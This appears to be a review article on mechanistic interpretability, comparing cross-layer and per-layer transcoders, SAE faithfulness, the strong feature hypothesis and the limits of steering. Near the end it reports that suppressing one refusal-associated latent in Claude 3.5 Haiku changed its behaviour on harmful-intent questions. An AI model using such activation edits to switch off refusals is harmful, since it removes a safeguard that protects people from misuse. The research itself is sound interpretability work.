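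They also built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on a few dozen prompts, using a public CLT and public per-layer transcoders. With the per-layer transcoders, each layer's share of the contributions to the model's preferred output grew steadily with depth, while with the CLT almost all of the contributions came from the first two layers.

Both results fit the prediction, but they would also appear if CLTs worked as intended. A model may compute "Copenhagen" early and then only strengthen it in later layers. A CLT that represents this with one early latent would shift activity and attribution towards the early layers without skipping anything.

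A more specific comparison used the MIT licence, a software licence that appears in very many files. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". In the graph from the per-layer transcoders, two groups of latents produce this prediction. One promotes any form of "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs in lists of such verbs. The CLT's graph has no such verb group. Most of its connections lead straight back to early latents for individual tokens, which suggests that the model has memorised the sentence.

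Lange and colleagues gathered evidence that the verb latents reflect something real. The latents fired as expected in 11 of 20 new texts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and did not fire in any of 20 control texts. Pushing the model's activations against these latents changed its prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same edit turned verbs into their "-ing" forms in a licence the researchers had invented, which the model could not have memorised.

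The edit shows that the model's output responds to these directions, and memorisation alone is unlikely to explain that response because the licence was invented. The edit does not show how much the verb latents contribute to "sell" in the real licence, where memory might be enough. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right here and that the intermediate structure could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders. The real licence is also a frequently repeated text, and on that kind of data Olah's single-layer transcoder learned a latent for something the network had not memorised.

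Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence from public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a latent that correctly summarised what neurons in several layers compute might not resemble any one of them either.

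Another check uses a circuit in GPT-2 Small that is already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Earlier research had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it, whatever the starting year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports on a CLT with about 590,000 latents for this model. Many of the latents were relevant to the task, but several looked different from the neurons. One influential latent promoted late years almost regardless of the starting year. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, and a third only for starting years from 6 to 14.

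A lookup table would contain narrow latents like these. However, the researchers picked the latents for their influence on the prompt about 1711, so latents specific to 11 were probably over-represented. They thought selecting latents over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit, closer to the one already known.

### Does it matter if the outputs agree?

One reader of the XOR study argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. A simple lookup table shows how such a test could come out. On all 16 ordinary inputs, four latents of the form

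$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a - b) \pm (c - d) - 3\big)$$

add up to the correct answer. Now let $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$. In the network, $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 + 1 - 1) = 2$, so $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$. The network outputs "true" even though $c$ and $d$ are equal. The lookup table gives 0, which is the logically correct answer and the wrong prediction of what the network does.

Lange and colleagues agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the model on new data, but thought faithfulness required more than that. For example, one system might multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. Both would multiply any pair of numbers correctly, so no input would distinguish them, but a description of how one works would be false of the other. The reader did not object to their definition of faithfulness, but still cared only about wrong predictions.

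The disagreement is smaller than it looks if predictions also cover interventions on the network. If we keep the ordinary input traced above but set $e$ and $h$ to zero between the two layers, the network's output changes from 1 to 0, because the second layer has nothing to add up. The CLT's output stays at 1, because none of its second-layer latents read $e$ or $h$. The two multipliers would also give different outputs under a suitable intervention, such as corrupting a running total that only one of them keeps. Someone who wants to edit a model or remove one of its abilities needs this kind of prediction to be right.

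### What interventions confirm

Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness in much the same way, by whether changes to the replacement have the same effects as corresponding changes to the model. They state that a CLT could have zero error on its training data and still have learned a different function. They give a likely example from the Copenhagen prompt, where per-layer transcoders show latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The CLT's graph doesn't show this interaction. If it does occur in the model, the CLT is unfaithful there.

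They therefore treat attribution graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original model. In a typical test, they suppress a group of latents by changing what they write over a chosen range of layers. They hold the outputs of the MLP layers in that range fixed at the edited values and let the rest of the model run as usual. When they ablated every latent in the graph on 20 prompts, the effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph had predicted.

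Part of that agreement is built into the method. With attention patterns held fixed, one latent's direct effect on another is the inner product of what the first writes with what the second reads, and the intervention adds exactly what the first latent writes. If a graph shows A activating B, B activating C and C promoting a word, suppressing A is nearly certain to weaken B, so only the effects on C and on the word really test the graph. The researchers also usually edit several latents at once and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect, so their case studies test the graphs only coarsely.

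This kind of test could miss the error in the XOR network. Suppressing the lookup latent removes $e$, $h$ and $i$ together, and the answer disappears, as the CLT's graph predicts. If the edit covers only the first layer, the answer still disappears, but because the second layer no longer receives $e$ and $h$. Either result seems to confirm the graph. The error shows up only when someone changes the intermediate values without changing the latent, and Lange and colleagues recommend this way of breaking the link between layers. Doing so in a language model requires some independent idea of where the intermediate values are.

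Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader comparison. They made the same change to the activations of the original model and its prompt-specific replacement, then measured how similar the effects were in later layers. Some changes pushed the activations in random directions, and others came from altering earlier latents. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences then grew quickly from layer to layer. Replacements with larger dictionaries matched the direction of the effects slightly less closely and their size much less closely.

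Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar scores, so skipped steps are unlikely to explain most of the divergence. Small errors in every layer would also accumulate, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixing the model's rescaling factors distorts the size of the effects. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level, predicting effects reasonably well a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later.

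## What the cases mean for claims about how a model computes

Errors like the missing middle step in the XOR circuit have four main causes, and a larger dictionary doesn't reliably cure any of them.

| Cause | Cases | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| The training objective | A latent for blue squares; the "short" latent that absorbed "starts with S"; the compound Einstein latent | Finds rarer features, but has more room for narrow latents that replace general ones |
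| The data | A curve that the network ignores; nameable latents in networks with random weights | More latents for structure that nothing uses |
| The assumed shape of a unit | Weekdays and character counts cut into named segments | At best, shorter segments of the same curve |
| The replacement of one mechanism by another | A latent for one repeated input; a lookup table in place of two XORs | More room for lookup entries |

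The network that squares a number is a borderline case, because its unused directions are by-products of its arithmetic rather than patterns in the data.

Absorption occurs even between perpendicular directions. Shi and colleagues therefore treat such failures as flaws in the tools that estimate features, not as evidence against superposition, the idea that networks store features in overlapping directions.

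The data can also mislead the person who names a latent. Shi and colleagues describe a study of the language model BERT by Bolukbasi and others (2021), in which people looked for patterns in sets of sentences that most strongly activated a given direction. They found patterns in 80 per cent of the sets for single coordinates and 82 per cent of those for random directions, but in only 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets. People gave one coordinate three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text.

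### The strong feature hypothesis

According to the strong feature hypothesis, a large enough catalogue of directions, each with a meaning people can understand, would describe everything a network computes. The idea comes from Anthropic's early work on superposition, in which Elhage and colleagues suggested that trained networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks where every feature has its own neuron. If so, undoing the superposition would recover the larger network, and the catalogue would be a list of its neurons.

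In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explains why such a catalogue would be valuable for safety. Showing that a model will never lie requires covering every possible input, including untested kinds, and a good average score on a test set can't do that. A complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over". Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what their toy models implied about real networks.

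There is a good argument for trying to catalogue a network's features. The number of possible states of a layer grows exponentially with its size, so nobody can inspect them all. If the states are combinations of $n$ features that are either on or off, $n$ catalogue entries cover $2^n$ states. Millions of entries might still be manageable if they form families. Olah mentions neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language, which we could describe with two variables, token and language, instead of a long list. We can also check claims about small circuits mathematically, which would give firm support to claims about the whole model.

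So far, no catalogue of features is close to complete. Shi and colleagues report that about 12 million of the 34 million latents in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet ever fired, and that its developers expected the full list of features to be orders of magnitude longer. Larger dictionaries also tend to perform poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and others in which a simple regression on the activations explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the squared size of an SAE's error.

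When researchers plot reconstruction error against dictionary size, the fitted curve levels off above zero. This suggests that adding latents may not be enough to eliminate the error, perhaps because part of the activations is not a sparse sum of directions. But that nonzero limit is an extrapolation, so it doesn't prove that every dictionary would leave some error.

### Loop counters and chess engines

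Smith's 2024 critique separates two claims within the hypothesis, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that every mechanism in a network works through directions with specific functions. The second is that each of these directions has a meaning people can understand in isolation.

Smith's example is a loop counter. Suppose a network repeats an internal step several times and stores the number of repetitions along one direction in its activation space. Later steps use this count to determine when to stop. The count is a unit of computation, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output. A researcher who read the passages that activate it most strongly would probably find no pattern and might discard it as uninterpretable. To identify its purpose, the researcher would need to know the rest of the program.

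Smith draws on Wittgenstein to argue that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. In small Pythia models, Smith had seen several latents that appeared to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. The examples that most strongly activated these latents across the whole dataset suggested narrower meanings, so names based on those examples would have missed what the latents did in the circuit.

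A longer catalogue might even make a network harder to understand. Smith compares such a catalogue to Borges's story about Funes, a man with perfect memory who gives every number its own name and cannot see why this defeats the purpose of a number system.

Smith's other main argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something *tacitly*, through how it behaves, without storing it as a separate item. For example, a network that finds legal moves for a knight may well have an internal picture of the board, but it still has to find the legal moves on that picture. At some point it must simply produce the right moves, and it may have no feature for the rule about how knights move.

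The chess program AlphaZero, a larger example, may choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions. It stores the decision but may not store the reasons anywhere.

This example is limited evidence about language models. AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that calls its network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. A catalogue that included the value of every position and the connections between positions could also describe the whole search.

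The argument is a more serious objection to checking a model's safety by going through a list of its features. Many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, but nothing inside them represents that goal. A model could likewise behave as if it had a goal that no feature on the list represents.

Smith later reviewed the essay and judged it too cautious, thinking its title should have said outright that the hypothesis was wrong. Smith now thought that any version of the hypothesis in which every feature has a human meaning fails, because if a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still need to explain how the feature understands the concept. Smith found the claim that directions are only the network's internal format more defensible, but remained sceptical of that too.

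The objection does seem to defeat a catalogue that lists features without their connections. An "Arabic" latent doesn't show whether the network recognised the alphabet or the grammar. If the catalogue also records how simpler features produce the "Arabic" one, we can trace the explanation back to the input, where it ends. Olah's plan always included circuits as well as features, so it is less exposed to this objection than a bare list. Smith still considers SAEs useful for exploring a model, as long as nobody mistakes their latents for the model's true variables.

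### Is "red square" just a translation?

Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude instead that tools must use information about how the model computes. Their core argument is hard to dispute, since two networks can use identical activations in different ways. But access to more of the network does not guarantee the right answer. The cross-layer transcoder trained on the XOR network learned to predict both layers and still skipped the step between them.

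The critic who called the choice between "red square" and "red" plus "square" moot had a more modest goal. On this view, a model has its own language, which researchers translate into ours, and knowing which human concepts are present would already be a great achievement. There are good reasons to expect that translation will be needed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using Fourier transforms. People would normally add and carry, and researchers understood the network's method only after analyzing its internals.

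A translation can also be useful without matching the model's units. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marks and others (2025) trained a classifier to recognise professions from a language model's activations. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier relied on gender. In the smaller of two models, a person read descriptions of the 67 latents that affected the classifier and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. The lowest accuracy for any group, measured on balanced data, rose from 24 to 76 per cent. In the larger model, the person switched off 43 of 46 latents, and the figure rose from 18 to 50 per cent. Switching off random latents made almost no difference, so the descriptions were accurate enough for this task, whether or not the latents were the model's units.

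The critic claimed more specifically that the influence of "red" on a later variable is just the combined influence of "red square" and "red circle". We can check this with a layer that stores colour and shape separately. Suppose a later variable weights red by 2, square by 1, and blue and circle by 0. The four object latents then contribute 3 for a red square, 2 for a red circle, 1 for a blue square and 0 for a blue circle.

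The two red objects contribute 2.5 on average, which is too high because it includes some of the influence of shape. But the two blue objects contribute 0.5 on average, and the difference of 2 is exactly the effect of changing blue to red. The critic is therefore right that the object latents contain this information.

The two descriptions also predict the same result for some interventions on a red square, but not for all.

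| Change to the activations | Later variable, using colour and shape latents | Later variable, using object latents |
|---|---|---|
| Replace red with blue | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the whole object | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the shape but keep red | 2 | No combination of latents describes this |
| Double the strength of red | 5 | No combination of latents describes this |

The object latents fail in the last two rows because each latent, and any sum of them, contains as much colour as shape. Combining them can turn a red square into a blue one but can't produce red on its own.

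The descriptions also differ in what they predict for combinations that nobody has measured. Given the contributions of the red square, red circle and blue square, the colour and shape description predicts that a blue circle contributes $2 + 1 - 3 = 0$. The description in terms of object latents does not constrain the blue circle's contribution.

The advantage reverses if the next layer has a neuron that responds only to red squares. Removing "red" then changes the neuron's response only if a square is present, so "red" has no fixed influence and "red square" is the simpler description.

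The choice of description therefore matters to anyone who takes the objects apart or combines them in new ways, but not to someone who only wants to know which concepts are present or to swap one familiar object for another. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. An approximate description can be enough for a practical goal, as it was for the profession classifier, and still give poor predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

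### Being misled and taking the long way

Olah sorts concerns about SAEs and transcoders by the harm each can cause. Failures of *mechanistic faithfulness* can lead people to believe false things about how a model works, while failures of *simplicity* only make the truth harder to work out. Olah considers faithfulness the more urgent problem because people can still learn true things from a tool that is faithful but clumsy.

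Some cases fit this division well. The lookup table for the XOR network is unfaithful because it predicts the wrong effect when someone edits the middle step. The ten latents for character counts are accurate as a group but give a longer description than the curve does.

Olah also argues that SAEs are safer than transcoders in this respect. An SAE models what the activations contain, and its latents are one way of dividing them up. If the latents are monosemantic and explain the activations, they may make the computation hard to follow, but they won't give a false account of it. A transcoder models a computation, so it can get the right outputs by the wrong method. Olah admits underestimating how big a change this was when researchers began to use transcoders.

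That reassurance about SAEs holds only if people draw no conclusions about computation from the latents. A dictionary with one latent per coloured shape may be just inconvenient when describing a layer, but it may mislead people who use it to predict what the next layer can do. Olah notes that many concerns involve both faithfulness and simplicity, and he regards faithfulness as a matter of degree.

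Leask and colleagues found that SAEs do not give a unique, complete list of atomic units. They advise researchers either to look for such units with other methods or to choose a dictionary size that suits their task. Benchmark results reported by Shi and colleagues support this advice. When the number of latents rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction and automated interpretability scores improved for every SAE design tested, but absorption got worse for every design except Matryoshka.

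If the choice of dictionary depends on the task, researchers can claim less about the model itself. "The model has a feature for Einstein" becomes "a dictionary of this size has a latent for Einstein", which can be true and useful but is partly a claim about the dictionary.

### Six levels of claims

Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale, which makes it easier to see how much a given result supports.

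| Level | Claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations contain some information about the feature | A decoder does better than a guess made without the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | A given kind of decoder can recover the feature to a given accuracy | An accurate linear probe |
| 3. Identification | The feature's own direction is known, apart from its sign and scale | A close match to a known direction in a toy model |
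| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction can stand in for the activations | The model behaves the same after the replacement |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removing or amplifying the feature has the expected effects |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to | Correct predictions about new interventions |

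A claim at one level does not always imply the claims at lower levels. A decoder can recover a feature accurately without revealing its direction, and the replacement for the XOR network reproduced every output by a different method. No level is quite the claim that a latent is a unit of computation. Level 6 comes closest, because an account with the wrong units should eventually lead to a wrong prediction if people test enough interventions.

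**Detecting a concept** needs only the first two levels, and often doesn't need a dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison by Wu and others (2025) on 500 concepts, in which five methods trained on small labelled datasets all detected the concepts better than SAE latents did. SAEs may have an advantage when nobody knows in advance what to look for, but the comparison did not test this.

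An accurate probe may also be detecting the ingredients of a concept rather than the concept itself. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah describes image networks that contain a dog head detector. The layer before it has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a linear probe can use these to predict a dog's head very accurately. The probe might still fail on a picture with all the parts in the wrong places, and its success on ordinary photographs would not prove that the earlier layer contains a dog head unit.

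**Explaining a decision** calls for level 6, because an explanation should identify the steps that led to the output and what would have happened if they had been different. Exact agreement on one prompt is not enough, because attribution graphs achieve it only by including error nodes. In the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, 39 per cent of the influence on the output, weighted by path strength, passed through at least one error node. With per-layer transcoders, the figure was 63 per cent. Shi and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers, in a set of case studies, gained a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small part of the mechanism.

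### Why steering is not enough

Steering falls under level 5. It is better evidence than detection because it shows that the model's output depends on the activations along a direction and doesn't merely correlate with them. But level 5 also requires the effect to follow the claimed pathway, and most steering experiments measure only the final output.

Many directions can steer the same variable, because a stronger push can make up for poor alignment with the direction a later layer reads. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.3, a push of about 3.3 changes the layer's reading as much as a perfectly aligned push of 1. It also adds a perpendicular component of length about 3.2, which may do nothing or may disturb something else. Researchers usually choose the strength by trial and error, so they can compensate for a poorly aligned direction without noticing. Any direction less than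 90 degrees from the one the layer reads would pass a steering test at some strength, provided the side effects didn't disrupt the rest of the network.

The model's text also can't show whether the next layer responds to a "red square" latent as a whole or to its parts separately. A latent can even affect the text indirectly, by activating the real unit in a later layer.

Measuring side effects helps expose poorly aligned directions. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Cassano and others (2026) with image generators, in which published methods suppressed unwanted concepts by turning down SAE latents. Visible flaws appeared in 43 to 61 per cent of the images, compared with 1 or 2 per cent without the edits. The latents were good for detecting concepts but poor for controlling them. When the researchers used one method's latents only to locate the unwanted concept and then replaced the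 affected patches, the share of flawed images fell from 57 to 16 per cent.

Steering may be weak because people chose the wrong latent, so it doesn't prove that a model lacks the unit. Wu and others scored methods from 0 to 2 on a combination of the concept's presence, fluency and how well the output followed instructions. SAE steering scored 0.17, a simple difference between average activations scored 0.24, and prompting scored 0.89. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later got much better results by using labelled examples to choose the latents, but prompting still scored higher.

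A large effect also doesn't prove that a latent is a computational primitive. Shi and colleagues describe an Anthropic update from November 2025 in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added harmful intent to the questions, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about chance. Turning down a single latent associated with refusal raised it to 93 per cent. This is strong evidence that the latent's direction affects the model's answers to these questions. But the update included no broad test of side effects, and the result could also occur if the latent were one part of a larger refusal mechanism or a mixture of several parts.

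### How a 2026 laboratory report words its claims

Anthropic is more cautious about what a latent's name implies in its May 2026 update, which Shi and colleagues also describe. Its researchers observed that two latents could fire on similar text and promote similar words, yet have different effects when used to steer a model. They gave a language model ten groups of three to five such latents and asked it which one in each group would steer a given prompt.

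In the table, 0 means that the right latent always came first, and random ranking would give 0.5 on average.

| Information about each latent | Average rank of the right latent |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most strongly | 0.457 |
| The same text and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same text and the later latents it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The text alone was barely better than chance, and information about the later latents helped more than the promoted words did. This fits Smith's view that meaning depends on use, and Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument that tools need information about the later computation. With only ten groups, though, the result supports either only weakly. Even with all the information, the model often ranked the wrong latent first, and Anthropic's researchers described choosing the right latent as far from solved.
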